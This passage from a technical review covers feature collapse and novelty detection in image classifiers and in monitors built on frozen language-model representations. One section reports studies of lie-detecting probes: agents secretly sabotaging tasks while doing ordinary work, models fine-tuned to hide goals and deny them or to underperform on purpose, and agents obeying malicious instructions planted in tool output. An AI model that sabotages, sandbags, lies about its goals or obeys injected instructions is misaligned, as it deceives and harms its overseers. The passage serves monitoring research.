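- Training minimizes the information-bottleneck loss, L = I(x; z) − β·I(z; y), which rewards information about the label and penalizes all information about the input.

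The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the features contain no information about the domain.

The published proof rules out every other kind of solution in turn, but there is a shorter route. Because the input fully determines z, I(x; z) equals H(z). All sufficient features have the same I(z; y), so the loss is lowest when H(z) is lowest. This entropy splits into two parts:

H(z) = I(z; y) + H(z | y)

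The last term is the information in z beyond the label. The first part is fixed, so at the minimum the last term must be zero, and z depends on the label alone. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so z contains no information about x_d.

For example, suppose satellite photographs show either residential or industrial areas, in either hazy or clear weather, and all four combinations are equally common. Features that record only the type of area take 1 bit, and features that also record the weather take 2. Both contain 1 bit of information about the label. The losses are 1 − β and 2 − β, so training favors the features without the weather.

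The argument implies that a classifier loses much more than domain features. At the minimum, z contains only the label, so all the differences between images of the same class disappear too. No useful classifier is that compressed. Networks normally train on a classification loss with no explicit penalty on information, and large ones have plenty of room for details they don't need. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

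A more basic gap is that the theorem covers only information within the training data. If every training image is a satellite photograph, any network's features contain zero bits about whether an image is a satellite photograph, because the answer never varies. That does not determine how the network responds to a handwritten digit. In the linear example, if s₂ is always 0 in training and A = (2, 1), the training features contain no information about s₂, yet the input (1, 100) has a feature of 102 and is easy to detect. The theorem predicts nothing about new inputs without something like weight decay.

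For partial compression, Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. Suppose that half of the inputs are familiar and half come from another domain, and that the features contain I bits about which is which. A detector that errs with probability e must then satisfy

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I

where H_b(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 0.1 bits, the detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time. With 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 11%.

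The inequality works in only one direction. Too little information guarantees errors, but errors do not prove that the information is missing, because the detector may use it badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not measure I(x_d; z) directly. Their results for the colon-tissue classifier show why it matters. A detector based on the classifier's confidence in its top class had an FPR@95 of 53.0% on images from other domains. Mahalanobis distance, applied to the same network, had 12.5%. Most of the first detector's false alarms were therefore not due to missing information. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% as the result for handwritten digits, but it is the average over eight image collections. The figure for digits is 38.2%.)

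### Class subspaces and effective rank

Mutual information is hard to estimate in a network with thousands of features, but variances are easy. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues split the covariance matrix of the training features in two:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first part describes how the class centers spread around the overall center, and the second describes how the images in each class spread around their own center. Two centers lie on a line and three lie in a plane. In general, C centers occupy at most C − 1 dimensions, which form the class subspace. A guard model that separates only "safe" from "unsafe" has a one-dimensional class subspace, which fits the single line in the plot of MOOD's features.

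A classifier needs its class centers to be far apart, and it gains nothing from differences within a class. If training shrinks those differences, the variance concentrates in the class subspace. The limit of this process is neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- The features of each class gather at a single point.
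- The class centers are equally far from each other, and as far apart as possible.
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class centers.
- The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest center.

According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), this arrangement is the best solution for deep ResNets and transformers trained with a penalty such as weight decay. Training may not reach that solution, but the training objective favors it. Neural collapse describes only familiar inputs. If novel inputs end up at the same points, the result is feature collapse.

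Yang and colleagues measure the concentration of variance by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

r_eff = exp(−Σ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18.

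To see what a low rank does to a detector, split each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, z∥, and a part outside it, z⊥. The squared distance between two inputs is then

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z∥ − z′∥‖² + ‖z⊥ − z′⊥‖²

Suppose the distance from a familiar input to its neighbors is about 0.5 inside the subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.02 outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A novel input has the same 0.5 inside but 0.04 outside. Its total distance is √(0.5² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.5016, compared with 0.5004 for a familiar input. The nearest-neighbor detector can't distinguish the novel input by a difference of 0.0012 when familiar distances vary by 0.1. But the novel input's distance outside the subspace is ten standard deviations above normal.

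Yang and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this example. If novel inputs match familiar ones inside the subspace, and both have little energy outside it (small ‖z⊥‖²), the two groups have nearly the same nearest-neighbor scores. The published bound on the difference between scores shrinks with τ², the limit on the average energy, but the proof supports only a looser bound that shrinks with τ. More importantly, the theorem limits the absolute difference, and a tiny difference is still enough for detection if familiar scores vary even less.

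Mahalanobis distance, which divides each deviation by the spread in its direction, can exploit such differences. But there is no difference to exploit if a novel input has no more energy outside the subspace than familiar inputs do. The method can also fail because many programs add a small constant γ to every variance, to keep the inversion of the covariance matrix stable when some variances are close to zero. If the training features have a standard deviation of 0.002 in one direction and a novel input deviates by 0.04, that direction adds 0.0016/0.000004 = 400 to the squared distance without the constant. With γ = 0.01 it adds 0.16, less than an ordinary direction adds for a familiar input. A smaller constant would preserve most of the signal.

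### Measurements on eight datasets

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, separately on eight single-domain datasets. They again used withheld classes as in-domain novelty, and they used digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays as out-of-domain novelty. The last two columns show the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance.

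| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Out-of-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 40.6% |
| Clothing | 31,500 | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 75.5% |
| Food | 50,250 | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.2% | 76.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 91.3% |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.2% | 70.7% |
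| Satellite | 14,625 | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 51.4% |
| Waste | 2,310 | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.5% | 57.5% |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.5% | 83.5% |

In the first six rows, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, and the 64 leading directions out of 2,048 hold at least 98% of the variance. Yang and colleagues call this condition domain-sensitivity collapse. The waste and rock networks resisted it, and the researchers think this is because pictures within one of those classes look so different that the network can't merge them without losing information it needs.

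The waste and rock datasets differ from the others in size as well as diversity, and are among the three smallest. All the networks trained for 300 passes through their data, so the rock network took about 1,500 steps and the kidney-tissue network more than 120,000. Weight decay and neural collapse both take time, but short training can't be the whole explanation, because the yoga network's effective rank fell to 4.5 with a dataset the same size as the waste dataset. The yoga network is an odd case of collapse because 65% of its variance lies within classes, and that variance must be concentrated in very few directions.

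The table shows that training on one domain can reduce features to a few directions, but not that this reduction causes missed detections. If it did, the collapsed networks should do worst on out-of-domain images. Instead, the kidney-tissue and clothing networks did best, and the rock network, which had the highest rank, was second worst. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between FPR@95 and the ratio of effective rank to number of classes is +0.43, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation. Eight datasets are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this correlation, and they differ in other ways. For example, the food and rock networks, which had the worst out-of-domain results, also had the lowest classification accuracy, at 53% and 67%.

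Comparing one network before and after fine-tuning avoids many of these differences. Yang and colleagues did this with DINOv2, a Meta model trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. They report that its effective rank falls during fine-tuning on a single domain while FPR@95 tends to rise, but they publish no figures for the fall in rank. With Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuning raised the average out-of-domain FPR@95 from 1.1% to 22.3%. The in-domain figure improved from 81.2% to 68.3%, because fine-tuning taught the network to tell similar classes apart.

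This is the best evidence in either paper that narrow training damages a detector, but it fits the rank theory poorly. Fine-tuning did no harm on the two tissue datasets. The damage was greatest for rocks (from 7% to 60%) and yoga poses (from 2% to 48%), followed by food and waste. Rocks and waste are the two datasets whose features kept a high rank in the ResNet-50. Fine-tuning can evidently make familiar and novel inputs harder to tell apart without reducing the features to a few directions.

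### How much of the signal survives

The 2026 paper also directly tests whether novel inputs lose their energy outside the class subspace. It trained 40 networks, using eight datasets with five choices of withheld classes for each. In 38 of the networks, novel inputs had more energy outside the subspace, on average, than familiar ones. Yang and colleagues predicted this, since they expect signs of novelty to lie outside the subspace, but their explanation of why detectors fail requires novel inputs to have very little energy there. A difference in averages doesn't guarantee that a detector can separate individual images, but it shows that training had not erased the signal.

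Their 2025 results on more datasets support the same conclusion. If training had removed all information about the domain, images from other domains should be hard to detect. The table gives the average FPR@95 for fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ten datasets.

| Detector | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top class | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy score | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbors | 64.4% | 25.8% |
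| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

The energy score combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes. Overall, out-of-domain images were easier for every detector to flag than in-domain ones. This pattern had exceptions on individual datasets, but the two distance-based detectors followed it on all six datasets that Yang and colleagues highlight. On satellite images, for example, the confidence detector had an FPR@95 of 41.3% in-domain and 49.8% out-of-domain, while Mahalanobis distance had 51.4% and 13.7%.

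The final layer helps explain the difference. Under neural collapse, its weights line up with the class centers, so it ignores any part of the features outside the class subspace. Detectors that use only the classifier's outputs miss that part, while a distance in feature space can capture it. The comparison is limited because a handwritten digit also differs from a satellite photograph in its class features. A digit has neither the roofs of a residential area nor the warehouses of an industrial one, so a network could reject it without keeping any information about the domain.

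Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, provide more direct evidence by changing only the detector. They took a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and split its features into the directions with the most variance and the remainder. They ran a nearest-neighbor detector on each part, rescaled each score by its mean and standard deviation on familiar images, and added the scores. This is the same fix as separately measuring the 0.04 in the earlier example. With handwritten digits as the novel inputs, FPR@95 fell from 31.3% for the ordinary nearest-neighbor detector to 2.3%. They did not retrain the network, so its features must already have contained the difference between the digits and the familiar images.

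The gain varied across collections of novel images. The average over seven collections fell from 36.8% to 26.7%, but the figure for one collection of scenes rose slightly. For a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, the average improved only from 57.1% to 54.6%.

The same experiments also show how much the choice of detector matters. On the CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis distance missed the digits completely, with an FPR@95 of 100%, while the energy score caught nearly all of them, with an FPR@95 of 0.01%. Mahalanobis distance did better than the energy score on single-domain datasets, and also on photographs of house numbers, where its FPR@95 was 44.3% compared with 87.2%. A poor result from one detector is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost the relevant features.

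In the linear example, incomplete training would have a similar effect. Suppose weight decay has reduced q to 0.01. Familiar inputs with the label +1 now have features between 1.995 and 2.005, and the input (1, 100) has a feature of 3. The network has suppressed the second number by a factor of 100, but the novel input still stands out because the familiar features vary so little. Detection depends on how far novel inputs lie from familiar ones relative to the spread of the familiar ones. Training on narrow labels shrinks both the distance and the spread, so novel inputs become harder to detect if the distance shrinks faster.

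### What happens when training forces tighter clusters

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this by shrinking the clusters with CenterLoss, an extra term in the training loss that pulls each input's features toward the center of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss. It raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%. But detection got worse, with the average AUROC over three kinds of novel input falling from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

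The difference of 0.0117 is small, and Ray compared the two versions using only one random seed. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. All five fell below the single run without it, but that run could have scored high by chance. The final score also came from a small network that Ray trained partly on photographs of house numbers, one of the three kinds of novel input, so the score does not measure the features alone.

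Yang and colleagues also tried supervised contrastive learning, another method that trains a network to give images of the same class similar features, on their single-domain datasets. It raised the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 16.2% to 34.7% for Mahalanobis distance and from 25.8% to 32.9% for nearest neighbors. This effect is much larger than Ray's, but the comparison is less controlled because the contrastive networks started from random weights, while the ordinary classifiers started from pretrained weights and may have kept some pretrained features.

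Harun and colleagues found the opposite: layers with stronger neural collapse were better at detecting novel images, with a correlation of 0.77. They measured collapse at several layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used the energy score for detection. They attribute the result to compact clusters overlapping less with novel inputs. The relationship may hold when classes are as varied as ImageNet's, because the network must then keep a wide range of features to predict the labels. Depth could also explain the correlation, since later layers are both more collapsed and better at recognizing objects.

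Harun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's features to sort images into new classes. Stronger collapse correlated with worse results (−0.60). A network can therefore lose the details that distinguish new classes from each other while still separating new inputs, as a group, from old ones.

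## Language-model monitors built on frozen representations

Like the vision model DINOv2, language models are pretrained on broad data before being fine-tuned for a narrow task. To avoid losing features learned in pretraining, a developer can freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and build a monitor on its representations. This should help if fine-tuning is what removes the features, and if the monitor can find the useful ones among everything else the model represents.

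### Two studies of RoBERTa with opposite conclusions

The early comparisons used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied assistants that sort requests into a fixed list of intents, such as checking the weather. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and 1,000 unsupported test requests, then applied Mahalanobis distance to its features to detect the unsupported requests. This detector had an AUROC of 0.984. When set to catch 95% of the unsupported requests, it also flagged 6.8% of the supported ones, compared with 11.6% for a detector based on the classifier's confidence.

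The fine-tuned features showed a pattern much like neural collapse, with requests of the same intent clustered tightly and the centers of different intents nearly perpendicular. Detection still worked because unsupported requests stood out in the directions where supported ones hardly varied, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had found with images. Podolskiy and colleagues saw no such clear separation in RoBERTa without fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning was crucial. They support that comparison with a plot but report no error rates for the untuned model.

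Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured both versions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify one dataset, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect texts from another. In the table, "missed" is the share of novel texts that pass at a threshold that lets 95% of familiar texts pass.

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Pretrained: AUROC | Pretrained: missed | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Fine-tuned: missed |
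|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Logical-inference problems | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.945 | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.990 | 1.2% | 0.961 | 20.6% |
| Film reviews | Single sentences from other film reviews | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.893 | 61.8% |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 0.550 | 93.9% | 0.877 | 46.7% |

The pretrained model is nearly perfect on the first three rows, which test out-of-domain novelty, but close to guessing on the last row, which tests in-domain novelty. DINOv2 showed the same reversal with images, so the pattern occurs in both language and vision. The two studies disagree because Podolskiy and colleagues were mostly testing in-domain novelty. The unsupported requests in CLINC150 are short commands to an assistant, just like the supported ones.

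This happened because fine-tuning spread the newsgroups apart in feature space. Before fine-tuning, their centers lay only about 1.5 degrees apart, so the whole dataset formed one compact cluster, and other kinds of text fell outside it. After one pass through the data, the centers were about 91 degrees apart, and unfamiliar texts could land in the gaps between them. More training made detection worse. With one fine-tuning method, the AUROC on the inference problems fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

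The pretrained model failed on new topics partly because of the detector. A nearest-neighbor detector on the same frozen features had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.550 for Mahalanobis distance, so the features did contain information about the new topics. Fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbor AUROC further, to 0.925.

The near-perfect results are also less impressive than they look, because the datasets differ in many ways. For example, a detector could separate full film reviews from single sentences of reviews by length alone. A chatbot monitor has a harder task, since a manipulative reply can have the same topic, length and tone as an honest one. If most of the failures withheld in MOOD resemble in-domain novelty, these studies would lead us to expect its result that guard features beat pretrained ones.

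### How fine-tuning distorts features without erasing them

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out one way in which fine-tuning does damage. They compared it with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer. Their theory covers a two-layer linear network, and a version with one feature is enough to show the effect:

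score = v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal, and the final weight v starts at 0. In the new training data, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 2. The score is then correct for every input, including those with nonzero x₂, which never occurred in training. Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 2, so b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. Because x₂ was always 0 in training, b₂ remains at 1. The input (0, 1) should score 2, but it scores about 1.25 after fine-tuning.

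Fine-tuning leaves the feature for (0, 1) at 1, unlike weight decay, which causes collapse by shrinking b₂ toward 0. Fine-tuning can still weaken a detector, because the features of familiar inputs spread 1.6 times as widely afterward. The same deviation of 1 then has 0.62 times its former Mahalanobis distance.

Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer, on ten image benchmarks where the test images differ systematically from the training images. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted ones (59% against 66%). Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning everything beat both methods. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it was about 10 points more accurate on shifted images and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. These experiments measured classification accuracy,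 so they do not show that the same procedure would improve novelty detection.

Freezing a model's representations can make a classifier less accurate. A linear classifier that Uppaal and colleagues trained on frozen RoBERTa features reached 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten.

### T3: a detector trained only on safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents T3, a method that uses frozen text features. T3 uses no harmful examples. It learns what ordinary safe text looks like and flags anything that differs from it.

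T3 uses three general-purpose embedding models, which are networks trained to give texts with similar meanings similar features. It scores a batch of n new texts against m safe reference texts as follows:

1. Each embedding model converts every text into a feature vector, which T3 rescales to length 1.
2. T3 draws a ball around each reference text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbors among the other reference texts. It draws a ball around each new text in the same way, using the other new texts in the batch.
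3. It computes four statistics for each new text. *Precision* is 1 if the text falls inside any reference ball and 0 otherwise. *Density* is the number of reference balls containing the text, divided by km. *Recall* is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball. *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains any reference text and 0 otherwise.
4. Four statistics from three embedding models make 12 numbers. A simple statistical model, fitted beforehand to the 12 numbers of safe texts, scores how unusual the combination is.

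Recall and coverage depend on what else is in the batch. If a thousand similar insults arrive together, each has close neighbors of its own kind, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference texts, which T3 can detect easily. If one insult arrives among safe texts, its ball stretches until it contains k safe texts from the batch. Safe reference texts come from the same distribution, so the ball contains about k/n of them, the same share as for an ordinary safe text, however strange the insult is. Recall and coverage therefore contain no signal about a lone harmful text, and T3 can detect it only through precision and density.

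Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of at most 1.6% on four test sets when using all four statistics, but between 21% and 35% when using only precision and density. The higher range is a better guide to the error rate on a service where harmful texts are rare and unlike each other.

The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, but its figures fit the reverse definition. On OR-Bench, a test of prompts that sound dangerous, T3's reported 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, and no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage. The table below therefore treats the figures as the share of harmful texts missed when 5% of safe ones are flagged. It shows the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data.

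| Test set | Harmful texts | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard HR | Violations of workplace policies | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments on news sites | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
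| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Requests that test the line between safe and unsafe | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The safe texts were mostly instructions and questions for an assistant. A tweet differs from those in style whether or not it is offensive, so T3 could score well on OffensEval without detecting offensiveness. Scoring harmless tweets as well would test whether T3 responds to offensiveness or only to style. Performance usually drops sharply when the harmful texts are also requests to an assistant, although AdvBench is an exception.

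The results in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained on English, detected toxic text in 14 languages with an AUROC of about 0.98 in each. A detector that flagged all foreign text would score about the same in every foreign language, and the MOOD monitor with Mahalanobis distance did flag nearly all harmless Swahili. High scores on harmful Japanese text, for example, are weak evidence that a detector recognizes harm unless it also leaves harmless Japanese text unflagged.

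OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same source and look alike. After training on 3,500 of the safe prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25% of the toxic ones. (The 22.17% above is for another version of T3.) Llama Guard 3, which was trained on harmful examples, missed 15%. T3's result is good evidence that it can detect harm, not just a change of style, though the 600 toxic prompts may have made each other easier to detect.

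T3 failed when the difference was smaller still. Ganguly and colleagues took pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and counted the reply that human raters preferred as safe and the one they rejected as harmful. T3 and every other method tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because even the preferred replies contain a lot of toxic text. But the two replies in a pair also often differ by only a few words, as do a false report of a successful function call and an honest one.

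Simpler detectors did not work on frozen features either. Mahalanobis distance on one of T3's embedding models had an AUROC of 0.224 on MaliciousInstruct, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The harmful requests were closer to the center of the safe texts than most safe texts were. General-purpose embeddings represent many properties of a text, so harm may account for little of the distance between two embeddings.

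### Linear probes read one direction

A developer who has labeled examples can avoid this problem by training a small classifier to pick the relevant information out of a frozen model. The simplest is a linear probe. If h(x) is the model's activations for an input, the probe computes

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

and flags the input if s(x) is high enough. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The language model does not change, so the probe cannot cause feature collapse inside it.

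The probe can still miss new kinds of deception, because it measures only one direction. Suppose a model has two activations and w = (1, 0). Honest replies have activations near (0, 0), and the lies in the training data are near (3, 0). A new kind of deception at (0, 5) gets a score of b, about the same as an honest reply, because w gives the second activation zero weight. The model still represents the new deception clearly, and a distance-based detector on the same activations would place it 5 units away from the honest replies.

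Ordinary training tends to produce this outcome, much as it led the linear image classifier to ignore its second input. If w starts at zero, training barely moves it in directions that are nearly absent from the training examples. The failure is easier to repair in a probe, because the activations still contain the information and a developer can train another probe without changing the model.

A probe depends on the particular model it was trained on, because an update to the model can change the activations while w stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a shift of about 1 degree in the features cut the AUROC of a toxicity classifier from 0.85 to 0.50. They simulated the updates with artificial noise, which was probably much larger than they state. By their formula, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about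 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The advice to retrain a probe after every update is still sensible, but the experiment does not show how much damage a real update would do.

### FIBS: training probes on many kinds of falsehood

A probe will detect a new kind of deception if the model represents it partly along a direction the probe already measures. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to make this more likely by training probes on varied examples. Their dataset, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half the transcripts contain a falsehood. Almost all the falsehoods are contextual, meaning the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the transcript. In most families, the assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?",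 and replies truthfully or falsely.

The researchers trained several kinds of probe on frozen models. One averages linear probes from six layers. Another replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that reads the same activations. Two larger designs combine information from many tokens and layers.

They then tested the probes on sabotage in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

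The probes had not been shown sabotage in training. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and scored the difference in the probe's output. If the agent had sabotaged the task, "No" was a contextual falsehood like those in training. This method makes a narrow monitor more general, but someone has to choose the question. For BashArena, the researchers asked about "a hidden side task", which specifies the kind of misbehavior to look for. A monitor for unknown failures would need a vaguer question, and less specific questions produced false alarms on the long BashArena episodes.

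A harder test used falsehoods that no reader could identify from the transcript. The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of a model to each pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. The probes separated true denials from false ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a version trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this version may not have believed it had the goal. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the behavior.

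Training on contextual falsehoods can transfer to lies of a different kind, but it is less clear that the training data are the reason. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a falsehood, without a probe, gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for one of the larger probes. The models may already represent truth and falsehood in a form that is easy to read.

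More data improved detection of sabotage, with no sign of leveling off between about 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts. But every sample in that experiment drew equally from all 28 families, so the result shows the value of more examples at a fixed level of variety. It does not answer the question MOOD raised about variety.

The comparison between probes gives some support to the one-direction argument. On most of the larger models, all the designs had similar AUROCs on SHADE-Arena, but on Kimi K3 the linear probes reached 0.89, the small neural networks 0.94 and the two larger designs 0.98. The linear probes and small networks read the same activations, so the gap between them comes from how they process those activations. The larger designs also had access to more tokens, which may explain why they scored higher still.

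A monitor with a high AUROC still needs a threshold for raising alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate on one large model, the best FIBS probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a text monitor. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test episodes, which a developer could not do. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) instead fixed the threshold in advance on separate data, using a probe trained to predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

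## A penalty on the network's gradients: DUQ

Freezing a pretrained model protects its features but gives up whatever fine-tuning would have added. A developer can instead train the whole network with a penalty for being insensitive to changes in its input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) did this with an image classifier called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) and introduced the term "feature collapse". The paper tested DUQ only on small images, and later methods have replaced its penalty.

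### Centroids and kernel scores

An ordinary classifier's confidence scores sum to 100% across the classes it was trained on, so it assigns even a picture of something else to those classes. DUQ scores each class separately, so all the scores can be close to zero for such a picture.

For each class c, DUQ keeps a centroid e_c, a point that represents the typical features of that class. A matrix of trained weights W_c first adapts the network's features f(x) to the class. The score is then

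K_c(x) = exp(−r² / 2σ²), where r² = ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / n

Here n is how many numbers the centroid contains, so r is the typical difference per number. The length scale σ sets how quickly the score falls as r grows. With σ = 0.1, the value used for images, the score is 0.96 when r is 0.03, 0.61 when r is 0.1, and 0.01 when r is 0.3. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats the input as novel if that score is low.

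The training loss for each image is −log K_c for the correct class plus −log(1 − K_c) for every other class. This pulls the image's features toward the correct class's centroid and away from the others.

The centroids have to move too, because the features change during training. Researchers had tried similar networks in the 1990s and largely abandoned them, partly because the centroids were unstable. DUQ makes each centroid a running average. If every batch of training images contains the same number from class c, the update is

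new e_c = γ·e_c + (1 − γ)·(average of W_c f(x) over the batch's images of class c)

with γ usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, a centroid moves only 0.1% of the way toward each batch's average, so it takes about 700 batches to cover half the distance to a new position. Training also needs weight decay, because otherwise the loss keeps pushing the centroids further apart.

These changes solved the old accuracy problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DUQ without its penalty reached 92.4% accuracy, the same as an ordinary classifier. But a low score can still be ambiguous. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an image halfway between two centroids appears far from both, so DUQ may confuse a borderline case with a novel one.

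### Why the penalty has two sides

The version of DUQ described so far can still ignore an input number that its labels don't depend on, as the linear classifier did. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that ignoring the number is dangerous if it is a medical measurement, but correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't determine how sensitive the network should be.

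DUQ adds sensitivity through an extra term in the training loss:

λ·(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, a list of how fast the total score changes as each input number changes. The length of the gradient measures the network's overall sensitivity near x. The penalty is zero when that length is 1 and grows as the length moves away from 1 in either direction. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss.

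A one-sided penalty applies only when the gradient is too long:

λ·max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)

| Squared length of the gradient | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | λ |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.56λ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3λ | 9λ |

The one-sided penalty makes the network smooth but does not prevent collapse. A network that gives every input the same features has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its penalty is zero. In terms of the bi-Lipschitz condition, the one-sided penalty encourages the upper bound but not the lower one. The two-sided penalty also discourages collapse, because it equals λ when the gradient is zero. The outer square is essential for this. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) prints DUQ's penalty without the square, and that version would encourage collapse because it is lowest when the gradient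 is zero.

The two-sided penalty also discourages the network from merging images within a class. The score K_c is flat at its peak, so an image whose features sit exactly on a centroid has a gradient of almost zero, whatever the rest of the network does. The classification loss pulls every image toward that point, and the penalty holds it slightly away. The score need not fall much as a result. With σ = 0.1, an image at r = 0.01 still scores 0.995, but its score already changes by about 1 per unit of r.

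Even so, the penalty does not guarantee the lower bound. In the earlier network that receives two numbers and keeps only the first, the score's gradient can have length 1 and come entirely from the first number. The penalty is then zero, but (1, 0) and (1, 100) still have identical features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the penalty controls only the total length of the gradient, so the network could satisfy it by being sensitive in a single direction. Training also applies the penalty only at the training images, while collapse concerns inputs elsewhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge the problem of direction and call their explanation of why the penalty works "speculative", so the case for it rests on experiments.

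### The two-moons demonstration

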